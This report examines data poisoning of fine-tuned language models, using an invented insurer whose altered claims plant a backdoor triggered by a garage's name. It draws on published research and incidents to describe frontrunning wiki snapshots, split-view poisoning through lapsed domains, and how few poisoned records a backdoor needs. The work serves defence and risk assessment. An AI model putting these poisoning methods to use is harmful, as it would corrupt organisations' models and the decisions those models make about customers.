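# Training-Data Integrity as a Security Concern in Fine-Tuning on an Organisation's Own Data

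## What fine-tuning on internal data is, and what data integrity means

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a particular task or organisation. For example, a company can fine-tune a general-purpose language model on its past insurance claims or support tickets so that the model can sort new claims or answer new tickets. The model learns from these records how to respond to different inputs. Anyone who can change the records can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing its software, so the integrity of training data matters for security as well as accuracy.

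The example throughout is an invented insurer with a file of 100,000 past claims. Each record contains the customer's description of the loss and the route that a claims handler chose: pay at once, send for ordinary review, or refer to the fraud investigators. The insurer fine-tunes a language model on this file to build a claims-triage assistant, which reads new claims and proposes a route. Before the training, someone altered 250 of the records, or 0.25% of the file, and the insurer does not know. All 250 mention the same repair garage. Handlers had sent every one of them for review or investigation, but the file now gives the route as "pay at once".

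### How fine-tuning changes a model

The base model is the model before the organisation trains it. It consists mostly of weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that determine how it turns a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developer set these weights in an earlier and far larger round of training. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and needs a set of records. Each record is one training example, usually a prompt and the answer the organisation wants.

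*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system similar to the invented one. The system uses an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, run on the company's own premises and fine-tuned on historical warranty claims, of which there were millions. In each record, the input is a customer's complaint and its cause, and the desired output is the corrective action the company recorded at the time.

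Training needs a number for the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and that number is the loss. Mo and colleagues use the standard form for language models:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{records}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(-\ln p_k\right)$$

Here K is the number of tokens in a record's desired answer, and p_k is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives to the k-th token after reading the input and the earlier tokens of the answer. Each token adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss, so a token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1. The training program then works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

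The program repeats this for one small batch of records after another. The fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 32. With batches that size, a single pass through the insurer's file takes 3,125 steps, and if the records are in random order, an altered claim turns up about once every twelve or thirteen steps. The program treats it like any other claim, because the formula has no term for whether a record is true or who last edited it.

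Fine-tuned models can follow the records they are trained on very closely. Mo and colleagues found that their model's proposal was nearly identical to the corrective action on file in about 80% of the cases they evaluated, a much higher share than commercial general-purpose models achieved. This is a good result for the company, but it measures agreement with what the company's staff wrote down. A model that had learned a falsified pattern from those records would also score well if the test cases contained the same falsification.

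Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computation. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) notes that, on insurance datasets of moderate size, a model with so many weights to adjust also tends to overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of the particular records it saw. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to address both problems. It freezes the base model's weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for example, holds about 16.8 million weights, but if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, training changes only 65,536 numbers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts the typical reduction at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small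 loss in quality. An adapter's small size is not in itself a protection, because the adapter learns from the same records through the same kind of loss function.

Preference training instead uses records of people comparing two answers or rating one, and it makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict people's choices, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the insurer's assistant drafts letters and handlers click on the better of two drafts, those clicks are training records and somebody could falsify them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these methods as fine-tuning, on the grounds that each updates the model's parameters and that the risks it surveys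 arise from the update.

An organisation does not have to run the fine-tuning itself. With a hosted service, it uploads a file of records, the provider trains the model, and the organisation sends queries to the tuned model over the internet. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and wrote in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now winding down the self-serve version. According to OpenAI's list of deprecations, organisations that had never fine-tuned lost access on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model they are built on. This matters for security because a customer who discovers altered records after the January date cannot train a clean replacement on the self-serve platform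 and will have to take the repaired data elsewhere.

### How retrieval differs

Many organisations that want a model to draw on their documents use retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short) instead of fine-tuning. When a question comes in, the system searches a document store and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model's weights don't change. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* calls retrieval the default pattern for enterprise systems that must answer questions about documents the vendor never trained on.

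Retrieval suits facts that change. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep adding to the document store, whereas a fine-tuned model holds a fixed snapshot of the organisation's records at the time of training. On cost, *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) found retrieval the most expensive design to operate, but the cheapest after accounting for the human labour it saved.

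A falsified document in the store can also do harm, because the model will repeat a wrong passage. But once the insurer deletes that document, later answers no longer draw on it. Deleting the 250 altered claims from the training file does not change an assistant that has already trained on them, because their effect is in its weights.

### What organisations fine-tune for, and how many do

Organisations commonly fine-tune a model on internal data to teach it their own terms and practices. *Responsible AI in Business* mentions proprietary product names, internal abbreviations and internal guidelines, along with the language of law and medicine. Response speed can also be a reason. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed agents (systems in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks). Only four of the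 agents had a firm limit on response time, and the teams behind three of those had tuned the model's weights.

However, only a minority of organisations fine-tune. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which the European insurance supervisor published in February 2026, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), reports that 21% of respondents fine-tune, 38% use retrieval and 27% do neither. Among the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied, 14 ran on off-the-shelf models, five used supervised fine-tuning (training on prompts with desired answers) and one used reinforcement learning. The teams complained that tuning takes a lot of work and that they must redo it whenever the base model changes version. Pan and colleagues found their cases partly through their own professional contacts and warn against reading the shares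 as fixed rates of use, so the 21% is a better estimate of how common fine-tuning is, at least among insurers.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning is becoming more common. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives at very large companies for the venture capital firm a16z, reported a move away from fine-tuning, towards better prompts and sending different tasks to different models. The sample was not random, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI. *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen*, from the consultancy Forrester, argues the opposite. It cites firms that have recently adapted open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with their own data, though it concedes that such releases are still "a relative trickle". One of its examples is the insurer Travelers, which announced in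 June that it had trained a model on millions of company documents, for uses including underwriting analysis and access to decades of institutional knowledge (Travelers, 2026). Even if the share of companies that fine-tune stays near a fifth, work of this kind is close to financial decisions.

### Data integrity, and the terms for tampering

Data have integrity when they come from their stated source and nobody has changed them without authorisation. The definition in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and three other countries, also includes whether the data conform to the organisation's business rules.

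Data integrity is different from data quality, which is how accurate, complete, current and representative the data are for their purpose. If a handler misroutes a claim by honest mistake, the record is of poor quality but its integrity is intact.

The table lists the terms that the rest of the report relies on, with an example of each from the invented insurer. The test figures are also invented.

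| Term | Meaning | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | The data's stated origin is the true one, and nobody has changed them without authorisation | 99,750 claims have it; 250 do not |
| Provenance | The documented origin of data and of every change to them since | A log shows that a claim entered the system on 3 March and that a named handler corrected its date in April |
| Data poisoning | Deliberately adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves | Someone rewrites the route on 250 claims |
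| Backdoor | A planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input feature is present | The assistant proposes immediate payment when a claim names the garage, and otherwise works normally |
| Trigger | The input feature that activates a backdoor | The garage's name |
| Attack success rate | The share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour | Of 200 test claims that name the garage and deserve a review, the assistant would pay 180 at once: 90% |
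| Clean accuracy | The share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves as intended | Of 2,000 test claims that do not name the garage, the assistant routes 1,880 correctly: 94% |

Poisoning is a broader category than backdoors and doesn't require a trigger. If someone had marked down the urgency of every water-damage claim in the file, the assistant might underrate the urgency of water-damage claims in general, and complaints would probably expose this sooner than they would a backdoor. A trigger can also be subtler than a name. Li and colleagues list research in which the trigger was a long text template, a theme or a cue in another language, and they recommend treating triggers as a class of conditional patterns.

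An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs both figures in the last two rows of the table to be high. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate was the share of texts with the trigger in which the model switched, and clean accuracy was the share of texts without the trigger in which it stayed in English. They also tested similar-looking but wrong triggers to see how precise the backdoor was. At the insurer, this would mean testing claims that mention a different garage with nearly the same name.

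A typical test before release measures only clean accuracy unless the test set happens to contain the trigger, so Souly and colleagues warn that such evaluations can miss a backdoor. The 94% in the table would look like a success. Finding out whether poisoning lowered accuracy on ordinary claims would require the score of a model trained without the altered records. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports performance on the original task before and after poisoning for the attacks it covers.

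### Why control over the data gives some control over the model

Machine-learning models "learn their decision logic from data", as the NSA puts it, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. In conventional claims software, a programmer writes the rule that claims above a certain sum go to review, and a colleague can read that line and object to it. A fine-tuned model has no such line to read, because any rule it has learned, such as one about a particular garage, consists of slight shifts across a very large number of weights.

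The model can learn the rule because training adjusts its weights to lower the loss. In the 250 altered claims, the garage's name always appears with "pay at once", so any change in the weights that links the two lowers the loss on all 250. Most of the other 99,750 claims never mention the garage, so a change that matters only when the name appears barely affects the loss on them, and training on them does little to reverse it. Training on unaltered claims that do name the garage weakens the link, because the link produces wrong answers on those claims. Experiments are needed to determine whether 250 records in 100,000 are enough to establish the link.

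Someone who can only edit records has partial control over the model, because they cannot set the weights and must rely on the training run to pick up the pattern. Li and colleagues distinguish this attacker from one who can read and rewrite the weights directly, and they find that current research on attacks most often assumes the attacker manipulates the training data. This also requires the least privileged access. At the insurer, an attacker would need permission to edit old claims, which far more people are likely to hold than permission to edit a model.

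## Where an organisation's data can be altered before training

The insurer's 250 altered claims could have been changed at several stages. After a customer describes a loss, the claim passes through the claims system, an export script, a storage account and perhaps a labelling company before the training program reads it. Different people can change the data at each stage, and some of them do not work for the insurer.

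Attackers differ in their access to the data. An outsider has no account on the insurer's systems and can only submit content through the normal channels, such as a claim form or a rating button. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor, can change existing records, and so can anyone who has stolen an employee's password. A compromised supplier provides the insurer with labels, software, datasets or storage that the supplier's own staff or intruders have tampered with. Suppliers can often change many records at once, and the logs that would show this are on the supplier's machines.

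The table follows the data from origin to training run. The arrangements are invented, like the insurer.

| Step | Who can write to the data | Access an attacker needs | Trace a change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and tickets | Customers and garages write the text; handlers choose the route | A policy, to add text; a handler's account, to change a route | The new claim itself; for an edit, a log entry, if the system logs edits to closed claims |
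| Staff wiki | All staff | Any staff account | A revision history with author and time |
| User ratings | Everyone who uses the assistant | An ordinary user account | A user name and time, if the system stores them |
| Export and cleaning | Data engineers; authors of the software libraries they use | Permission to change the script, or control of a library | Code history for the script; for a library, often only a new version number |
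| Outside labelling | The supplier's staff and contractors | A job as a labeller, or a break-in at the supplier | The supplier's logs |
| Model-written text | Staff who write the prompts; the developer of the generating model | Access to the prompts, or influence over that model | Prompts and outputs, if anyone kept them |
| Public datasets | The maintainers; owners of the websites a dataset points to | Control of one such website | A mismatch with the original, if a copy or hash of it exists |
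| Storage | Engineers, administrators, the hosting company | Write permission | Access logs; the earlier file, if the storage keeps old versions |
| Training job | Machine-learning engineers; the provider, if the service is hosted | Permission to change the job's code or settings | Job logs and code history |

### Claims, wikis and ratings

Much of the data an organisation keeps internally comes from people outside it. In a claim record, the customer or the garage writes the description, and the insurer adds only the route. Some of the handlers who chose those routes have left, so nobody can ask them about their decisions.

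The protections in the insurer's claims system are also suited to paying claims. While a claim is open, a wrong route causes a wrong payment or a delay, and somebody is likely to complain. Once the claim is closed, changing its route affects no payment, so people have little reason to watch for such changes. Fine-tuning gives those old records a use that the system's designers had no reason to plan for.

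An outsider can't change a route, but controlling part of a record can be enough for an attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested this with a dataset of about 400 million images and captions. In their own copy, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions already suited the attack and left every caption unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded in more than 90% of attempts.

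At the insurer, a group of policyholders could do the equivalent by submitting a series of small, genuine claims that all name the same garage. Handlers would rightly pay them at once, and the file would then link the garage's name to immediate payment. This would still be poisoning, because the group added the records to change the model. But every record would be authentic, so a check for unauthorised changes would find nothing. The pattern would probably be weaker than in the 250 altered claims, since the model could learn to associate immediate payment with small claims rather than with the garage. The group would also have to pay premiums, and their names would be on file.

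The insurer might also train on its wiki of claims-handling rules, which all staff can edit. The wiki's revision history records each edit, but an export copies each page as it stands at one moment, so it can include a malicious edit that is later undone. Carlini and colleagues studied this weakness on Wikipedia and called the attack frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month and works through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the corrections in the study took more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in the published copy, and into a median of 8.2% in the other languages they examined. They worked from past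 edits and made none of their own, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these percentages.

A company that exports its wiki on the first of every month has the same problem, probably with fewer people looking for bad edits. A bad edit made just before the export stays in the training file even if a colleague corrects the wiki page the next morning.

Ratings come from the assistant's own users. When an organisation feeds them back into training, part of its training data sits in the live system. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, points out that the data need protection there too. The NSA and its partner agencies want user feedback handled to the same security standard as other training data. Falsifying ratings of the insurer's draft letters takes a staff account if only claims handlers can rate them, but if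 customers can rate them too, outsiders can write training records directly.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a common example of this risk, but it is weak evidence because it is unclear whether users altered its training data. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was posting racist messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft later referred to a "specific vulnerability" but, as The Next Web (2016) noted, did not explain what it was. Neither statement establishes that users' messages had changed Tay's weights. Tay might only have repeated or built on what people had just written to it. The case is still good evidence that outsiders will organise to misuse a public system within hours of its launch.

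### Export and cleaning scripts

Before training, a script selects the claims, removes names and converts old route codes into current ones. Anyone who can edit that script can change records in bulk without an account on the claims system. One extra line in the route-code conversion could change "review" to "pay at once" wherever a particular garage appears. The original claims would stay correct, so an investigator who looked up the 250 claims in the claims system would see nothing wrong. To find the change, the insurer would have to compare the exported file with its source. If the script is in version control, the insurer can see who added the line, but there may be no history if an analyst ran the script once from a laptop.

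The script also runs code that the insurer did not write. OWASP warns that malicious software components in the development environment can access and poison training data. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures are best treated as a rough indication of scale.

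Security researchers believe the attackers designed this code to collect passwords and access keys, and there is no sign in these accounts that it altered anyone's data. The incident still matters for integrity because a stolen key gives the thief its owner's permissions. If a data engineer's key permits overwriting the training file, the thief can use it to do so, and the access log will show the engineer's name.

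### Outside labellers and generated text

Suppose 20,000 of the insurer's oldest claims have no route on file, and it pays a labelling company to read them and assign routes. These labels are harder to check than the handlers' routes because no earlier version exists. If a labeller falsifies a route, the insurer can detect it only by having a second person judge the same claim. Souly and colleagues include this risk in their threat model because organisations often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, which adversaries could infiltrate.

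The LiteLLM attack reached one such company, Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported on 2 April 2026 that Mercor had confirmed a breach. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with the company. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. It posted samples that included internal messages and videos of contractors at work. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* adds that the intruders may have accessed clients' datasets, and that Mercor had not commented on this.

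Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* stated that the attack "could have compromised data integrity". The worry is reasonable, but it is the outlet's own inference, and Mercor and the hackers have described only theft. The breach shows that intruders could get into a supplier of training data to several leading AI developers through a library that thousands of other companies also used, but it doesn't show that they changed any labels.

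An organisation can use text written by another model to replace or add to the work of human labellers. If the insurer has few landslide claims, it might ask a larger model to write several thousand realistic ones. The employee who writes the prompt can influence those records, as can whoever shaped the larger model, including anyone who managed to poison it. The NSA cautions that using third-party models trained on web data to train an organisation's own models can lead to behaviour that the designer never intended. Tracing such a problem is difficult unless the insurer has kept the prompts, the outputs and the version of the model that wrote them. Even then, there is no real event to compare a generated claim with.

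### Public datasets

An organisation may mix public data into its own, for instance so that a model keeps its general language skills while it learns about claims. Many large public datasets are only lists of web addresses with a caption or label for each. Every user downloads the content separately, so an attacker can change it after the maintainers publish the list. Carlini and colleagues called this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user get different content from the same address.

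An attacker can poison a dataset of web images without hacking, by buying lapsed domains that once hosted some of them. Domains lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and then anyone can buy them. Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets in 2022 and found that 1,000 dollars would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images, 60 dollars was enough for 0.01%. They bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

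To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers also searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain in their main comparison. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M.

Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image (a short code computed from the file's contents, which no longer matches if the file changes), and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large datasets that appeared later in 2023 had no hashes. Of those 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which are probably harmless, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In May 2025 the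 NSA still described split-view poisoning and frontrunning as viable threats, and it noted that Wikipedia's snapshots happen at known times.

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can reach everyone who downloads the dataset, but can't easily target one insurer's claims model. Keeping a private copy of the dataset prevents later changes but preserves anything that was already wrong when it was downloaded.

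### Storage and the training job

After the export, the training file stays in storage, sometimes for years if the insurer plans to retrain. Anyone with write permission can replace it with a file of the same name, and the earlier file is lost unless the storage keeps old versions. OWASP recommends keeping training data in separate areas so that, for example, application engineers who need to read the data cannot change it.

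Two breaches in October 2026 involved data that customers had entrusted to an AI provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, later that month, intruders came in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and gained access to "datasets and other AI-related data". *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), by the incident tracker Bureau of AI, summarises breach notices in which Uber said the hackers stole the provider's internal credentials and used them to enter Uber's account. Fireworks attributed the first attack to a financially motivated group, and both reports describe the incidents as theft. A customer in Uber's position would also need to know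 whether the stolen credentials gave permission to change datasets.

The last step is the training job. Whoever controls it can point it at a different file, leave out some of the records or interfere with the program. With a hosted service, the provider's engineers can do this too, and the customer sees only the settings it chose and the model it gets back.

In the best-known accusation against an insider at this step, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. It later sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars, which Insurance Journal (2024) called an unusual sum for a case against an intern. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it had allocated resources. BBC News' *TikTok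 owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024) reported that ByteDance denied rumours of more than 10 million dollars in damage and said its commercial models were unaffected.

These are one side's allegations, and they concern code. They do not include falsifying training records or planting a hidden behaviour. But a threat assessment that considers only fraudsters would miss the alleged motive, a workplace grievance. An employee with such a grievance gains nothing from a backdoor and may be content to see the project fail.

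### The base model

Even if every record is sound, the model that the insurer starts from may carry a backdoor, which no inspection of the insurer's own claims records would reveal. Li and colleagues describe attackers who alter a model's weights before anyone downloads it, and others who publish a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform and wait for users to merge it into their own models. When they reran attacks that edit weights directly, methods that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on recent open ones, so the danger may be smaller than some older papers suggest. The NSA advises customers to ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but such a certificate covers only what the developer has discovered.

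### How often this happens

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of someone altering an organisation's fine-tuning data to change what its model does. Research provides little evidence of how practical such an attack would be. Carlini and colleagues observe that a very large literature on poisoning assumes the attacker can modify the dataset, and they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Souly and colleagues also give the attacker control of some records in their experiments, and write that the practical feasibility of gaining such control in fine-tuning is "less well studied".

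Attacks that alter training data may be common and go unnoticed. Data theft tends to become known, because thieves advertise what they took and breach laws require companies to notify the people affected. Someone who has altered training records has nothing to sell and good reason to keep quiet, and the resulting errors may look like ordinary model mistakes.

There is a good argument that poisoning attacks are rare. An attacker with a handler's account can usually profit sooner by changing the route on a live claim and collecting the money. To profit from poisoning, they must wait for a training run whose date they may not know and hope that the model picks up the pattern. Poisoning becomes more attractive when the model will handle far more claims than one corrupt handler could, or when staff review live payments closely but barely check old records. An insurer estimating its own risk has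 to start from who can write to its data and what they would gain, because past incidents provide almost no basis for estimating a rate.

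## How few altered records can change a model

An attacker who can edit the insurer's closed claims has to decide how many to change. Changing more makes the planted behaviour more reliable, but it also makes the tampering more likely to be noticed. Researchers have often stated the number needed as a percentage of the training data, which implies that a file ten times as large needs ten times as many altered records. By that reasoning, the insurer's 99,750 sound claims would help protect it.

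In recent experiments, a few dozen to a few hundred altered records were usually enough to create a simple backdoor, and adding clean data did little to prevent it. The insurer's 250 altered claims exceed most of the thresholds that researchers have measured for simple behaviours in fine-tuning, so its assistant has probably learned to propose immediate payment when a claim names the garage. The main uncertainty is how many unaltered claims name the same garage.

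### Count against share in fine-tuning

The best evidence comes from a study published in October 2025 by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Each training file contained ordinary questions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned records, in which a harmful request carried the trigger and the answer complied. Each file had as many refusals as poisoned records, so the model was also trained to refuse when the trigger was absent.

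The researchers varied the number of poisoned records separately from the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. They trained five models for each setting and reported the median, because results can vary between runs with identical settings. A given number of poisoned records worked about as well among 100,000 clean records as among 1,000, even though they made up a far smaller share of the larger set.

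They also searched for a formula that fitted the Llama results. With n for the number of records in the file and k for the number of poisoned ones, they arrived at:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{k})}$$

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned records in a file of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a file of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that file size had little effect on the number of poisoned records needed.

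Behaviour without the trigger stayed normal. One model, trained on 1,000 records of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but wrong trigger. General benchmarks would not have exposed the poisoning either. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned without any poison only 50%, so somebody comparing the two fine-tuned models would have preferred the poisoned one. Fine-tuning itself had lowered the scores, partly because the models had stopped answering in the multiple-choice format.

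The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The model needed more poisoned records than Llama before it complied with harmful requests, and the researchers could not determine why, since OpenAI does not publish how the service trains. In a second test on the same service, the trigger made the model answer in German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records in total. Most settings were run only two or three times, and many at the largest size only once. The figures still matter to an organisation that uses a hosted service, because it uploads the training file itself, so an attacker who has altered that file needs no access to the provider.

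### Why more clean data helps so little

A simplified derivation shows why the number of clean records can drop out of the calculation, though the derivation leaves out much of how real training works.

Suppose that training makes one pass through the file in batches of B records. The learning rate r, which sets the size of each step, stays constant. A record's gradient for a given weight is the rate at which the record's loss rises as that weight increases. After each batch, the program averages the gradients of its B records and moves the weight by r times that average, in the direction that lowers the loss. One record i, with gradient gᵢ, therefore contributes this much to the change in the weight:

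$$\Delta w_i = -\frac{r}{B}\, g_i$$

Now consider a weight that affects the output only when the trigger is present. Its gradient is zero for every clean record without the trigger, so over the whole pass only the k poisoned records contribute:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{r}{B}\; k\, \bar{g}$$

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the poisoned records. The formula does not include the size of the file. With 250 altered claims and batches of 32, training on a file of 10,000 claims takes about 313 steps, and each batch contains an average of 0.8 altered claims. In the insurer's file of 100,000, the altered claims' average push per step is a tenth as strong, but there are ten times as many steps.

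Each altered claim also changes the weight less as the model learns, so the first ones account for most of the change. Suppose the weight adds to the model's score for "pay at once" whenever a claim names the garage, and let p be the probability that the model gives to that route. With the loss function used for language models, the gradient of an altered claim is −(1 − p). When p is 0.1, each altered claim raises the weight by 0.9 × r/B, but when p reaches 0.9, each raises it by only 0.1 × r/B.

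Clean claims that do name the garage are a different matter. If the correct route is "review", such a claim lowers the weight by p × r/B. With k altered claims and m clean ones of this kind, the two pushes balance when k(1 − p) = mp, which gives:

$$p = \frac{k}{k + m}$$

If 25 unaltered claims send the garage's customers to review, the 250 altered ones can push p to about 0.91. With 250 unaltered claims, p settles at 0.5, and with 2,500, at about 0.09. p therefore depends on the share of altered records among claims that mention the trigger. In this model, adding a few hundred correctly routed claims about this garage would lower p, but adding 100,000 claims about other garages would not. The same number of altered records therefore has more effect for a small local garage than for a national chain that appears in thousands of claims. These probabilities are not predictions, because a real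 model could also use other details of a claim to tell altered claims from unaltered ones.

Experiments have measured several ways in which the simplification fails. For example, it implies that a learning rate one-sixteenth as high requires sixteen times as many poisoned records, but when Souly and colleagues made that change on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, less than fivefold. This may be partly because widely used training algorithms rescale each weight's steps according to its recent gradients, so a weight that rarely receives a push moves further when it does.

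The weights in a real model also serve many purposes, so training on clean records can weaken a backdoor even if none of them contains its trigger. When the team fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned records first, followed by only clean ones, the attack's success rate had fallen to nearly zero after 100,000 clean records. The attack worked best when the records were shuffled, as they usually are. Poisoned records then appear throughout training and probably restore the backdoor as clean records weaken it.

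Poisoned records placed at the very end of training worked if there were at least 100 of them, but 20 were too few. They largely failed when the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many real runs, because the last records then changed the weights very little.

Further training weakens a backdoor faster when it targets the planted behaviour than when it uses ordinary clean data. The researchers had two GPT-3.5-Turbo models that switched to German on the trigger, and trained them on English answers to German questions. About 100 such records brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. The researchers knew what the backdoor did, but the insurer does not. Other researchers have also planted backdoors that survived safety training.

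### The same pattern in pretraining

Souly and colleagues also tested pretraining, the developer's original training of a base model. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained every combination three times.

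The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's at its standard amount of text. The team measured success by how much perplexity, which is high when text is close to random, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 poisoned documents.

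The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining. It is also a simple behaviour that does little harm. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

In further tests with a model of 6.9 billion parameters and the switch to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The attack also needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches, which is another effect the derivation does not account for. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, so ten poisoned examples in one batch would have less effect than ten spread over ten batches.

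The pretraining result matters when the insurer chooses a base model. Developers usually train a base model further, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, before releasing it to customers. The paper did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives a realistic version of that training, but the German backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in a small simulation of it. The insurer fine-tunes the model after that stage, so no later training would weaken the effect of poison in its own file unless the insurer trained the model again.

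### Tests on tasks closer to office work

Answering in German is very different from triaging claims. The closest published test to the insurer's case is in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single-author preprint. Lelle trained an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sort user prompts into "benign" and "injection" (text that tries to make a language model disregard its instructions). The training data included 546 clean records. Each poisoned record was an injection with a rare technical reference in front and the label "benign", just as the insurer's altered claims combine a garage's name with the wrong route.

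| Poisoned records added | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 73% | 96.3% |
| 24 | 94% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The middle three rows are averages of three runs, and the other two come from single runs on a test set with only 60 injections. An adapter trained without poison also had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, so clean accuracy did not reveal the poisoning. The success rate rose from almost nothing to 100% within 15 records. If a similar threshold applied at the insurer, deleting 225 of its 250 altered claims and retraining might not remove the behaviour, because the other 25 could still plant it.

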